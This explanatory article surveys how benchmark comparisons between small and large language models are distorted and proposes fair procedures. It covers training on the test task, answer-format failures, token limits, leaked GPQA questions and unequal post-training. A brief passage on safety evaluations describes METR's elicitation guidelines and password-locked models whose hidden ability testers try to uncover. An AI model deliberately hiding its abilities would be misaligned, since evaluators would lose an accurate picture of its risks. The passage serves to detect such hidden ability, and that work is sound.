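Pretraining can also prepare models unequally for a test. From late 2023, developers increasingly put instructions and question-answer pairs into pretraining data, or chose the data mix based on benchmark results. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured how much this distorts comparisons in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier, and split them into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after.

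Newer models often had more pretraining compute, so the researchers had to separate the effect of age from the effect of compute. They estimated compute F as 6 × parameters × training tokens, in floating-point operations (FLOP), and fitted

$$\text{accuracy} = r + \alpha\,\max(0, \log F - f_0) + \theta N$$

Here r is the score from guessing, f₀ marks the compute at which scores start to rise above guessing, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same compute.

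Next, they fine-tuned every model for three epochs on the same task data and repeated the fit. For multiple-choice tests, the data was about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks. For mathematics, it was about 600,000 problems. The table shows the size of the difference between newer and older models in percentage points:

| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
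| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| BBH, a set of reasoning tasks | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The remaining difference is not statistically significant on the first four tests, but newer models keep a significant advantage on MMLU-Pro and the hardest MATH problems. The fine-tuning data may not have resembled those two tests closely enough. For example, most of its multiple-choice questions had four options, while MMLU-Pro questions have ten. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro questions to four options, the advantage fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant.

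Two further experiments make the paper's explanation more convincing than the alternative that fine-tuning simply makes all models look alike. In one, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the older models on the task data. The copies then scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, close to the real gap between newer and older models. Training both the copies and the originals on the task then removed this advantage.

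The other experiment used ARC, a set of school science questions. Newer models led by 12 points when the questions had lettered options, but had almost no advantage when the same questions were scored by the probability the model gave to the full text of each answer. Memorised answers would have helped in both formats, so the newer models had probably become better at answering lettered questions.

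Fine-tuning lets much smaller models beat guessing on MMLU. Without it, scores rose above the 25% expected from guessing only at around 10²² FLOP, roughly the compute used to train Pythia 6.9B. After fine-tuning on 64,000 task examples, they did so at around 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly the compute used to train Pythia 410M, which has a seventeenth of the parameters. A tester who skipped the fine-tuning would wrongly conclude that models between those two sizes knew nothing about the subjects MMLU covers.

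Fine-tuning also changed the rankings, moving the average model by 4.8 places on MMLU and one model by 16. Before fine-tuning, Qwen 1.5 looked better than Llama 2 and far better than Pythia, but afterwards all three families had about the same relationship between compute and score.

The correction assumes that task training eventually stops helping and that every model reaches that point. The recipe also differed slightly between models, because the researchers lowered the learning rate for several whose accuracy had fallen. To check whether the settings favoured older models, they gave each newer model the best of five learning rates, which changed the MMLU difference by only about one point. Nearly all the training examples were under 600 tokens, so the experiment provides little evidence about long reasoning traces or AIME.

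### Scores at or below chance

Older results on GPQA-Diamond show that failing to follow the answer format can distort a comparison. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain (2025) analysed Epoch AI's tests and found that most models below about 10²⁴ FLOP did no better than guessing. Some did worse because they could not handle the question format. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, scores rose by about 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute.

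Even after instruction tuning, chat models from 2023 and 2024 did not always give their answers in the format a benchmark required. In Epoch AI's data, Llama 3 8B scored 30% and Yi-1.5-34B scored 6%, although both had used about 7 × 10²³ FLOP and Yi had four times as many parameters. The prompt asked for a last line with "ANSWER:" and a letter. Random letters would be right 25% of the time, so Yi's 6% suggests that the scorer found a valid letter in no more than about a quarter of its outputs. This makes the comparison unfair to Yi, the larger model.

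We can also use the 12-point trend to judge how serious a formatting failure is. With the same training tokens, a model with eight times the parameters uses eight times the compute, so the trend predicts a lead of 12 × log₁₀ 8, or about 11 points. A large model that loses 11 points to formatting would score no higher than a model an eighth of its size.

The 10²⁴ threshold no longer holds. Pretraining Nanbeige4-3B on 23 trillion tokens took about 4 × 10²³ FLOP (6 × 3 billion parameters × 23 trillion tokens), and the finished model scores 82.2% on GPQA-Diamond. This compute estimate excludes its post-training and its larger teacher model. Still, Denain also notes that newer models generally beat older ones with the same compute.

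### VibeThinker-3B

In June 2026, the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo reported a 3-billion-parameter model that scored 94.3% on AIME 2026. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, compare it with models of very different sizes, including these (scores in percent):

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | IMO-AnswerBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3B | 94.3 | 76.4 | 70.2 |
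| Qwen3.5-4B | 4B | 84.0 | 48.7 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671B | 94.2 | 78.3 | 82.4 |
| GLM-5 | 744B | 95.8 | 82.5 | 86.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1T | 93.3 | 81.8 | 87.6 |

Several facts support the AIME score. It is an average over 64 answers per problem, so sampling luck had little effect. The model started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a base model from 2024, so its pretraining can't have included the 2026 exam. The developers also removed post-training examples that shared runs of words with the tests. Many researchers treat a drop in scores on questions newer than the training data as a sign of contamination, a practice that Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) reconsider in *Test of Time*. VibeThinker-3B shows no such drop. It scored 91.4% on AIME 2025 and slightly higher on AIME 2026. It also passed 123 of 128 attempts at 32 programming problems from LeetCode contests held in April and May 2026.

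So three billion parameters are enough to solve nearly all of a current AIME. One clear success shows this, however the larger models were trained.

VibeThinker-3B's scores don't show that size makes little difference to ability in mathematics, because the model had extensive post-training. The developers ran SFT for five epochs on a broad set of reasoning traces and two more on the hardest problems. They followed this with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science, another round of SFT on the model's own best solutions, and a last round of reinforcement learning on following instructions. We know what a 3-billion-parameter model scores after this training, but not what DeepSeek V3.2 would score after the same training. The large models also had extensive post-training, but with different recipes and priorities.

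AIME 2026 is also too easy to separate these models. VibeThinker-3B gets 28.3 of the 30 problems right on average, and the three large models score within 2.5 points of one another, which is less than one problem. IMO-AnswerBench has 400 olympiad-level problems, and scores on it are further from the maximum. VibeThinker-3B still does remarkably well there for its size, but it trails Kimi K2.5 by 5.4 points and GLM-5 by 6.1, with a standard error of about 2 points on each score.

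The large models' scores come from their developers' reports and from public leaderboards, not from tests under VibeThinker-3B's protocol. Copied scores can vary a lot. The VibeThinker-1.5B report lists a 3-billion-parameter SmolLM model at 26.9% on AIME 2025, while the later VibeThinker-3B report lists it at 36.7%.

On GPQA-Diamond, VibeThinker-3B trails the three large models by 12 to 17 points. Xu and colleagues explain this gap with their Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis, which is similar to the earlier argument that facts take up more of a model's parameters than reasoning habits do.

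Size can't fully explain VibeThinker-3B's 70.2% on GPQA-Diamond. Qwen3.5-4B is only slightly larger and scores 76.2%, and Nanbeige4-3B-Thinking scores 82.2% with the same 3 billion parameters. VibeThinker-3B began as a base model for programming, and its developers concentrated on tasks with checkable answers, so part of its shortfall on science probably comes from those choices. Judging what small models can know from this score would be as unfair as judging what large base models can do in mathematics from their AIME scores before fine-tuning.

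### Token limits

Giving both models the same token limit is unfair to a model that writes longer answers, because more of its correct answers get cut off. If the limit cuts off a share c of the answers a model would have gotten right, its score drops by cC, from C to S = C(1 − c). Suppose two models would each score 60% without a limit. If the limit cuts off 30% of the small model's correct answers and 10% of the large one's, they score 42% and 54%, a 12-point difference caused entirely by the limit.

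A German research consortium ran into this problem while testing Soofi S, a base model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, report that their test software at first stopped each output at a blank line or after 1,024 tokens. Many step-by-step solutions ended before they reached an answer. The consortium then removed the blank-line rule, raised the limit to 4,096 tokens and retested all the models. These are the results on Minerva-500, a mathematics test:

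| Model | First settings | Corrected settings | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soofi S | 9.8% | 79.4% | 69.6 points |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 5.6% | 64.0% | 58.4 points |

The two models have the same architecture and took the same test, yet the first settings lowered one model's score by 11 points more than the other's. Soofi S's lead shrank from 15.4 points to 4.2. According to Droste and colleagues, the strongest models' scores were lowered most.

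If both models get the same generous token limit, the large model can use more computation, because each token it generates takes more. Generating text takes roughly 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. Leaving aside the extra computation needed for long texts, a 3-billion-parameter model can therefore write 30,000 tokens with the computation a 30-billion-parameter model needs for 3,000. Equal treatment can mean giving both models the same number of tokens or the same amount of computation, so evaluators need to state which they used.

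VibeThinker-3B's tests set no limit below the model's own maximum length. Its developers also report a higher AIME 2026 score, 97.1%, from a procedure called Claim-Level Reliability Assessment. For each problem, the model writes 32 solutions, picks out five important claims from each and checks them. A solution's vote for its final answer has the weight

$$r = \left(\frac{\text{claims that pass}}{5}\right)^5$$

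so a single failed claim cuts the weight from 1 to 0.33. The answer with the highest total wins. Writing 32 solutions with 3 billion parameters takes as much computation as writing one solution of the same length with 96 billion, before the checking. Setting 97.1% against a large model's score from single answers is therefore a comparison between a model with extra help and one without it. The 94.3% is the better figure to use, though the two models' token limits may still differ.

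### Leaked test questions

Contamination makes the shortfall negative, and Soofi S is a well-documented example from July 2026. Its pretraining data included QA-base, a collection meant to teach test formats using paraphrased training questions from 25 benchmarks. GPQA has no training questions, but the whole test was published as one file on Hugging Face, which labels such a file "train" by default. The consortium's software selected files by that label, so paraphrased GPQA questions, including those in GPQA-Diamond, entered the training data in English and German.

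Outside readers found the questions soon after the consortium published the data. The training curves had shown no sign of them. During the last main stage of pretraining, which included QA-base, the GPQA-Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, a gain of about 22 questions. This looked normal because other scores also rose in that stage, by 9.0 points on the science and engineering part of MMLU and by 18.3 on the programming test HumanEval. QA-base made up about 0.05% of the stage's data.

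We can't tell exactly how many of the 11 points came from the leak, but comparing Soofi S with Nemotron 3 Nano gives some indication. When Soofi S came out, the consortium reported a 9.6-point lead over Nemotron on GPQA-Diamond, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026). On the science and engineering part of MMLU, Soofi S leads by only 1.1 points, and on MMLU-Pro it trails by 0.2. The GPQA-Diamond lead probably came mostly from the leak, since it nearly disappears on similar tests.

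The consortium withdrew its GPQA-Diamond results and recalculated the averages for all 16 models without them. It also found the same labelling error for three other benchmarks, none of which it had used in its report. It now checks its training data for runs of words shared with its test questions. This catches copies but can miss paraphrases and translations, which were the problem here. VibeThinker-3B's developers used the same kind of filter.

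The error came to light because the training data was public. Most developers don't publish theirs, so when an open model is compared with a closed one, both may have trained on test questions, but only the open model's leak is known. Training data can also inflate a score without containing any test questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) uses Olmo 3, whose training data is public, to argue that modern training data includes examples that work much like benchmark questions. A model that trains on them may improve more on the benchmark than on other problems.

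### Base models that have already seen reasoning traces

Comparing two base models may not avoid the problem of unequal post-training, because developers now put much of the same material into pretraining. In the last main stage of Soofi S's pretraining, SFT examples made up 8.5% of the data and reasoning data another 11.8%. Together, they came to about 1.3 trillion tokens, more than 60 times the size of Olmo 3's reasoning SFT dataset. Droste and colleagues say this early exposure makes the later change to SFT less abrupt and strengthens the base model's step-by-step reasoning.

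A base model like this should have a small shortfall when prompted, since it has already learned how to write a solution. On Minerva-500, Soofi S scores 79.4%, while Apertus 70B, an open Swiss model with more than twice the parameters, scores 33.7%. Prompted scores can't show whether that 46-point lead comes from better mathematics, practice with the form of the answers, or both.

Giving both models the same light SFT helps, but may not remove the whole difference. Nanbeige4-3B-Base is an example. Synthetic data made up 15% of its 23 trillion pretraining tokens, and that data included long reasoning traces as well as textbooks, lecture notes and question-answer pairs. After fine-tuning on the same 500,000 examples, it beat Qwen3-8B-Base every time, but by very different margins:

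| SFT dataset | Qwen3-8B-Base on AIME 2025 | Nanbeige's lead on AIME 2025 | Nanbeige's lead on GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 29.6% | 11.2 | 4.5 |
| Ring-Lite | 35.8% | 9.5 | 2.6 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 47.1% | 2.1 | 1.6 |

The more an SFT dataset helped the Qwen model, the smaller Nanbeige's lead became. We would expect this if part of the lead came from early practice with reasoning traces, because a good SFT dataset gives Qwen the practice it lacked. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues saw newer models lose their advantage in a similar way. Three datasets are too few to be sure, and a 2.1-point lead on AIME is less than one problem. But a reader who saw only the Nemotron row would rate Nanbeige's pretraining much higher than one who saw only the OpenThoughts3 row.

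Whether early exposure to reasoning traces makes the comparison unfair depends on what the comparison is for. A laboratory choosing a base model to build on has no reason to correct for reasoning traces in pretraining, because they are a real advantage. But they are a confounder for someone who wants to know what extra parameters contribute. Nanbeige4-3B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base differ in size, developer and data, so Nanbeige's win shows that good data can outweigh a size difference of more than two to one, but not that the size difference had no effect.

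### Comparing finished products

Everything so far concerns comparisons of underlying ability. Someone choosing between two finished models can reasonably object that none of it matters to them. A company that will use a model as is gets S, the performance the developer brought out, and doesn't benefit from any unused ability. If a small model does better because its developer spent more on post-training, that work is part of what the company is paying for, so the comparison shouldn't correct for it.

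This is a good argument, and published scores are often reliable enough to support such a choice. When Epoch AI compared developers' reported GPQA-Diamond scores with its own tests, most agreed closely, and systematic overstatement was rare. VibeThinker-3B's 94.3% and its lower score on science questions are both useful to a buyer who needs competition mathematics and can run only a small model.

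The test conditions still have to match the buyer's. A model that needs 40,000 tokens to solve a problem won't reach its published score in a product that allows 4,000. Leaked questions matter even more to a buyer than to a researcher, because the buyer needs a model that can answer questions outside GPQA-Diamond. Training on the test task is a milder problem because it can produce real skill, but that skill may be narrower than the score suggests, and few buyers have work that resembles AIME problems.

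A buyer who plans to fine-tune a model needs a different comparison, because fine-tuning will change the model that was scored. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues make this point about base models, which developers rarely use without adapting them first. In the Qwen3 example, a buyer who saw the 4-billion-parameter model at 52.9% and the 8-billion-parameter model at 37.9% would be right to use the smaller one as it is. If the buyer had good training data and planned to fine-tune one of the two original base models, the larger one would be the better choice for AIME.

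## How should models of different sizes be compared?

The right way to compare a small model with a large one depends on what the result is for:

| Purpose | Training before the test | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking pretraining runs | The same light SFT for every run, with the learning rate tuned for each | Post-SFT scores at several amounts of SFT data |
| Choosing a product | Only what the developer did | Scores under the buyer's own token limit and budget |
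| Measuring the effect of size | The same SFT for models from one family | The difference and its margin of error |
| Estimating the most a model could do, for a safety evaluation | Whatever raises the score most | The highest credible score |

Each pretrained model needs its own SFT learning rate because pretraining can change which rate suits it. Yano and colleagues tried SFT rates from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ on each of their pretrained models. Some models had finished pretraining at a much higher learning rate than others, so a single SFT rate could have favoured one group.

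To measure the effect of size, the models should come from one family, because models from different developers also differ in their pretraining data.

### Estimating the most a model could do

In a safety evaluation, underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it. To help evaluators avoid underestimates, METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote guidelines for estimating what a model could do after a moderate amount of extra work, such as fine-tuning by someone who steals the weights.

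The evaluator gives the model at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, and tests the version that performs best. The evaluator then looks at the remaining failures on a set of development tasks, kept separate from the final test, and sorts them into three kinds:

| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: unrelated to ability and easy to fix everywhere | A bug cuts off the task instructions | Fix it and rerun the task, or count it as a success |
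| Real: no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a technical concept | Leave it, after trying to fix such failures on the development tasks |
| Tradeoff: a fix for one task may do harm on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it, or leave it after working on the most common failures beforehand |

On GPQA-Diamond, a mistake in chemistry would be a real failure, while an unreadable answer letter would be a spurious one. Ren and colleagues saw scores drop early in SFT, when answers became too long, and this drop looks like a tradeoff.

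At the end, the evaluators state that they know no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. They can check the whole procedure on a password-locked model, whose hidden ability they know. *The Elicitation Game* tests several elicitation methods on such models. Fine-tuning worked best. Showing the model worked examples and supplying the start of the answer were fairly effective, but changing its internal activations was not.

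When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet used them for a full evaluation or confirmed that the three kinds of failure are distinct. METR hopes that a small, experienced team could do the work within a month, and warns that the result can be too high if evaluators wrongly treat real failures as spurious. That risk is acceptable when the aim is to avoid underestimating a model, but it is a bigger problem when the aim is to measure the effect of size, because the evaluators' judgement and effort affect each model's score.

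### A procedure for measuring the effect of size

1. Compare models at the same stage of training. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scores 28.7% on AIME 2024, and the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B scores 12.3%. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from the same teacher scores 52.3%, so the small model's lead came from its post-training. For base models, also report any SFT data or reasoning traces in the pretraining mix.

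2. Fine-tune every model on the same data, and repeat the comparison with at least one other dataset. Nanbeige4-3B-Base led Qwen3-8B-Base by anywhere from 2 to 11 points on AIME 2025, depending on the dataset. The traces should come from different teachers, since a teacher's style can suit one model better than another.

3. Search the same learning rates for every model, with the same number of trials. Choose the best rate on development problems that are not in the final test. Otherwise, the search will pick up lucky scores.

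4. Fine-tune on several amounts of data and plot the scores. One model can lead after 1,000 examples and trail after 100,000. Each point should come from a separate, complete training run, because a checkpoint from the middle of a run may be in a temporary dip.

5. Give the models the same token budget, or the same computation per answer, and state which. Report what share of each model's answers reached the limit. If the share is large for either model, raise the limit and test both again.

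6. Sample many answers to each problem and report the average with its margin of error.

7. Check for contamination. Use an exam that is newer than the models' pretraining data, and search the SFT data for paraphrases and translations of test questions as well as copies.

8. Publish the prompts, the outputs, the scoring program and every setting. Readers can then see whether a low score came from wrong answers, unreadable answers or answers that were cut off.

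### Identical settings or separate tuning?

Researchers disagree about the third step. Some use identical settings for all models. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026), for example, fine-tunes Qwen3, Mistral and Gemma models with one configuration. This approach takes little compute, is easy to repeat, and stops researchers from putting more effort into a model they favour.

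But the shared settings may suit one model family better than others. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025) covers many base models and tests 96 combinations of settings on Llama3-8B to find suitable ones. If the best settings for Llama3-8B work less well for other models, using the same recipe for all puts those models at a disadvantage.

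The alternative is to tune each model separately. *TabiBERT* (2025), a study of Turkish language models, searches for the best settings for every combination of model and task. This is meant to make differences in score reflect the models' design rather than how well the settings fit each model.

The objection is that a model's results depend on how much effort goes into tuning it. A developer who tries 50 settings on its own model and five on a rival's will probably find better settings for its own. The extra trials also give its own model more chances to score well by luck, as happens when a tester picks the best of many protocols. Large models are at particular risk of being tuned too little, because each trial takes more compute.

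The main experiments in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) use Qwen3 models. To repeat them on Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers set a separate learning rate but kept the batch size, number of epochs and other training settings the same.

In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) measured the effect of the learning rate on nine Qwen3 and Llama models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They used four datasets from customers of their company, Baseten, and trained each model on 5,000 examples for one epoch. Most runs used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning.

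For LoRA, the best learning rate was about 10⁻³ at every size and in both families. Using that rate everywhere raised validation loss by less than 0.01 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms) compared with tuning each case separately. This means separate tuning gave each correct token at most about 1% more probability on average. Rules fitted to one family also predicted good learning rates for the other.

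This is good evidence that a shared learning rate can be fair if it is well chosen, but a badly chosen one can favour small models. At 3 × 10⁻³, three times the best rate, the larger models became unstable first. Llama-3.1-8B ended up worse than before training in all 16 of its LoRA runs at that rate. A tester who used only this rate would conclude that fine-tuning helps small models and harms large ones.

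The number of passes through the data (epochs) can also affect models of different sizes differently. In the same study, validation loss was lowest after about two epochs and then rose, faster for Qwen3-1.7B than for the 8-billion-parameter models. But scores on the customers' tasks held steady or improved through eight epochs, so stopping based on validation loss alone would have ended training too early. Scores on development problems would be a better basis for choosing the number of epochs.

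Validation loss is also a poor way to compare models from different families. On some datasets, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size but did worse on the task. When the model and training recipe were the same, lower loss usually meant better task performance.

The findings may not carry over fully to AIME. Answers in the customers' datasets averaged at most about 3,000 tokens, far fewer than many reasoning traces. When O'Neill and colleagues updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, the best learning rate was roughly twice as high for the datasets with the longest answers as for those with the shortest. The models had probably also been instruction-tuned already, since the 8-billion-parameter models scored 78% on a test of following instructions before the study's fine-tuning.

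The best compromise is to give every model the same search for good settings rather than the same settings. The tester tries the same learning rates and numbers of passes on every model, and uses the same development problems to choose each model's best settings. The tester then reports one comparison at shared settings and another at each model's best settings. If both put the models in the same order, the ranking doesn't depend on which comparison is used. If they don't, the tester should tell readers that the ranking depends on the tuning.

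### Seeds, settings and hardware

*A Sober Look* gives the best-known evidence for the steps on sampling and publication. Researchers from Tübingen and Cambridge tested nine models in the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter size classes, changing one part of the evaluation protocol at a time. A model's average score moved by up to 15 points when they changed the temperature and by up to 8 when they changed top-p, a setting that excludes the least likely tokens.

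They also ran the same models on five computer clusters. The AIME 2024 score of one 1.5-billion-parameter model varied by up to 8 points between clusters, and the score of a 7-billion-parameter model varied by up to 6. Small differences in numerical precision can change which token a model generates, and that may change the rest of the solution.

The testing software also seemed to affect scores, but the evidence is weaker. One 7-billion-parameter model scored 22.2% on AIME 2024 with one program and 17.7% with another. Those are averages over only three runs, so chance could explain the difference. A second model scored 26.6% with both programs.

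The researchers then retested published models, using ten runs for each AIME score and suitable settings for each model. These are some of the results:

| Model | Extra training | AIME 2024, before → after | AIME 2025, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1, 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 28.7 → 28.9 | 22.3 → 21.3 |
| STILL-3, 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 28.7 → 34.7 | 22.3 → 24.0 |
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 |
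| LIMR, 7B | Reinforcement learning | 20.7 → 30.7 | 8.7 → 7.8 |
| OpenThinker, 7B | SFT on reasoning traces | 12.3 → 30.5 | 7.3 → 26.0 |
| OpenThinker2, 7B | SFT on reasoning traces | 12.3 → 53.0 | 7.3 → 41.0 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but those gains almost entirely disappeared. LIMR gained 10 points on AIME 2024 and none on AIME 2025. The paper attributes such patterns to overfitting, but leaked 2024 problems could have the same effect. The SFT gains held up on both exams. They don't show that SFT is the better method in general, because the SFT models learned from much stronger teachers and started from lower scores.

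The paper is probably too strict about some of the smaller gains. It counts STILL-3 as showing no significant improvement. The standard deviation of a single AIME 2024 run was 5.5 points for STILL-3 and 4.8 for its starting model. An average of ten runs is about three times as precise, so the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{5.5^2 + 4.8^2}{10}} = 2.3 \text{ points}$$

The 6-point gain is 2.6 times that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance on these 30 problems. It is much less certain that STILL-3 is better at competition mathematics in general, since it gained only 1.7 points on AIME 2025.

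Under the paper's reporting standard, testers should run small tests at least ten times and report the mean and standard deviation. They should tune temperature and top-p separately for each model, then keep them fixed across tests. They should also use the chat template an instruction-tuned model expects, allow enough tokens, recognise equivalent forms of an answer, and release their code, prompts and outputs.

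The paper later appeared at the 2025 Conference on Language Modeling, according to the references in *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025). Some testers now use many more runs than the paper's minimum of ten. For AIME 2026, the developers of 801-30B-A3B sampled 32 answers per problem and allowed up to 262,144 tokens for each.

### Labelling what was compared

Even a careful comparison can mislead if readers don't know how much training each model had. *No Second Run* handles this well by reporting results for 801-30B-A3B at three labelled levels. Here they are for 801-30B-A3B and its strongest rival among the base models:

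| Level | Tests | 801-30B-A3B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base against base | 13 general tests | 73.1% | 76.7% |
| Identical SFT | 13 general tests, partly different | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| Light SFT against full post-training | 4 agentic tests | 58.4% | 34.8% |

In the last row, 801-30B-A3B's only post-training was the SFT on 6.33 billion tokens, while Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had its developer's full post-training. The team calls this a reference point, not a like-for-like comparison. Without that label, a reader might think the 24-point lead shows which base model is better.

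Even with the labels, the comparisons are imperfect because the tests change along with the training. The large lead appears only on agentic tests, in which models carry out long tasks with software tools, and 801-30B-A3B's pretraining data included many examples of such work. Running the same tests at every level would be more informative.

The agentic average also depends heavily on KernelBench, a test of writing efficient code for graphics processors. 801-30B-A3B scores 77.6% on it, and no other model in the comparison exceeds 44%. Without KernelBench, 801-30B-A3B averages 52.0%, slightly below the 53.2% of Flint-40B-A2.5B, a model specialised in programming.

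### A plan for comparing a 4B and a 30B model

Comparing Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with Qwen3-4B-Base after the same fine-tuning gives little evidence of how an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model, which uses all its parameters for every token, would perform. The larger Qwen model has 30.5 billion parameters but uses only 3.3 billion for each token, so it needs slightly less computation per token than the 4-billion-parameter model. O'Neill and colleagues found that the larger model's instruction-tuned version reached about the same loss after SFT as an ordinary model with 8.5 billion parameters.

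The researcher prepares two sets of 20,480 reasoning traces from different teachers, each trace at most 16,384 tokens long, and trains for eight passes, as Ren and colleagues did. The development problems are AIME 2024 and the 250 GPQA questions outside GPQA-Diamond. The final tests are GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2025 and 2026. The researcher also reports AIME 2026 results separately to check for contamination.

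To choose a learning rate, the researcher tries three values on about 2,500 traces from each dataset. If the best value is the highest or lowest of the three, the researcher extends the range for both models. The best of these runs also provide the first point on the plot of scores against the amount of training data. One run on 7,500 traces from each dataset gives the second point, and runs on all 20,480 traces, with three random seeds, give the third.

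O'Neill and colleagues found that tripling the number of fresh examples lowered validation loss by about 20% on one dataset and 8% on another, whether the model had 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters. If AIME scores behave similarly, the two models' curves should be roughly parallel, and the amount of data will matter little to the comparison.

Each of the three fine-tuned copies of a model answers every AIME problem 16 times and every GPQA-Diamond question four times. To find the smallest difference the plan can reliably detect, we combine the standard error of the difference, SE, with the variation between training runs:

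$$d_{\min} = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{R}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation between training runs and R is the number of seeds. The factor 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. For σ we can use the 1.7 points on AIME and 0.8 on GPQA-Diamond that Ren and colleagues measured with Qwen3-14B-Base. SE comes from the assumptions in Miller's example, plus a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' chances of solving a given problem. For one SFT dataset, this gives:

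| Test | Questions | Answers per question | SE, points | Smallest detectable difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 30 | 48 | 5.5 | 15.8 |
| AIME 2025 and 2026 | 60 | 48 | 3.9 | 11.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 12 | 2.4 | 6.9 |

The plan would probably detect a difference as large as that between Qwen3-14B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base, which was 18 points on AIME and 15 on GPQA-Diamond after the same SFT. It would probably miss a difference as small as the 5 points between Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base. If the 30-billion-parameter model behaves like one with 8.5 billion, its lead could be that small, so failing to find a difference would not show that the models are equal.

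Even unlimited answers per problem would lower the smallest detectable difference on the two AIME exams only from 11.5 to 11.1 points. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 280 problems, even if training runs did not vary. That is more than nine years of AIME exams, and the older ones are likely to be in the pretraining data. A larger test such as IMO-AnswerBench, with 400 problems, would be more useful if both models can solve a fair share of it.

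For the cost of training, *No Second Run* gives a useful figure. Its team trained a model with the same architecture as Qwen3-30B-A3B on very long texts at 2,543 tokens per second on each processor. A full run on 20,480 traces processes at most 20,480 × 16,384 × 8 = 2.68 billion tokens, which takes 293 GPU-hours at that speed. The estimates for the 4-billion-parameter model assume that time is proportional to the parameters used per token:

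| Stage | Runs per model | Tokens per run, at most | GPU-hours, 30B-A3B | GPU-hours, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate search, 2,500 traces | 6 | 0.33 billion | 215 | 260 |
| Middle point, 7,500 traces | 2 | 0.98 billion | 215 | 260 |
| Main runs, 20,480 traces | 6 | 2.68 billion | 1,760 | 2,130 |
| Total | 14 | | 2,190 | 2,650 |

The whole plan needs about 4,800 GPU-hours of training. The true figure should be lower, since most traces are shorter than the maximum and shorter texts are faster to process. A single trial in PostTrainBench takes 10 GPU-hours. LoRA would save memory but little time. It needs about two-thirds as much arithmetic as full fine-tuning, but in O'Neill and colleagues' measurements, each training step took almost as long.

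Testing the 12 final models will generate about 280 million tokens if their answers are as long as those of Ren and colleagues' fine-tuned model. That is less than 1% of the number processed in their training. Testing will take up a larger share of the computing time, because generating a token usually takes longer than training on one.

Using only 2,500 traces throughout would cut training to about 800 GPU-hours. A set of that size gave Qwen3-14B-Base most of its gain. But a small model may need more examples to reach the same share of its gain, so the smaller set could exaggerate the larger model's lead.
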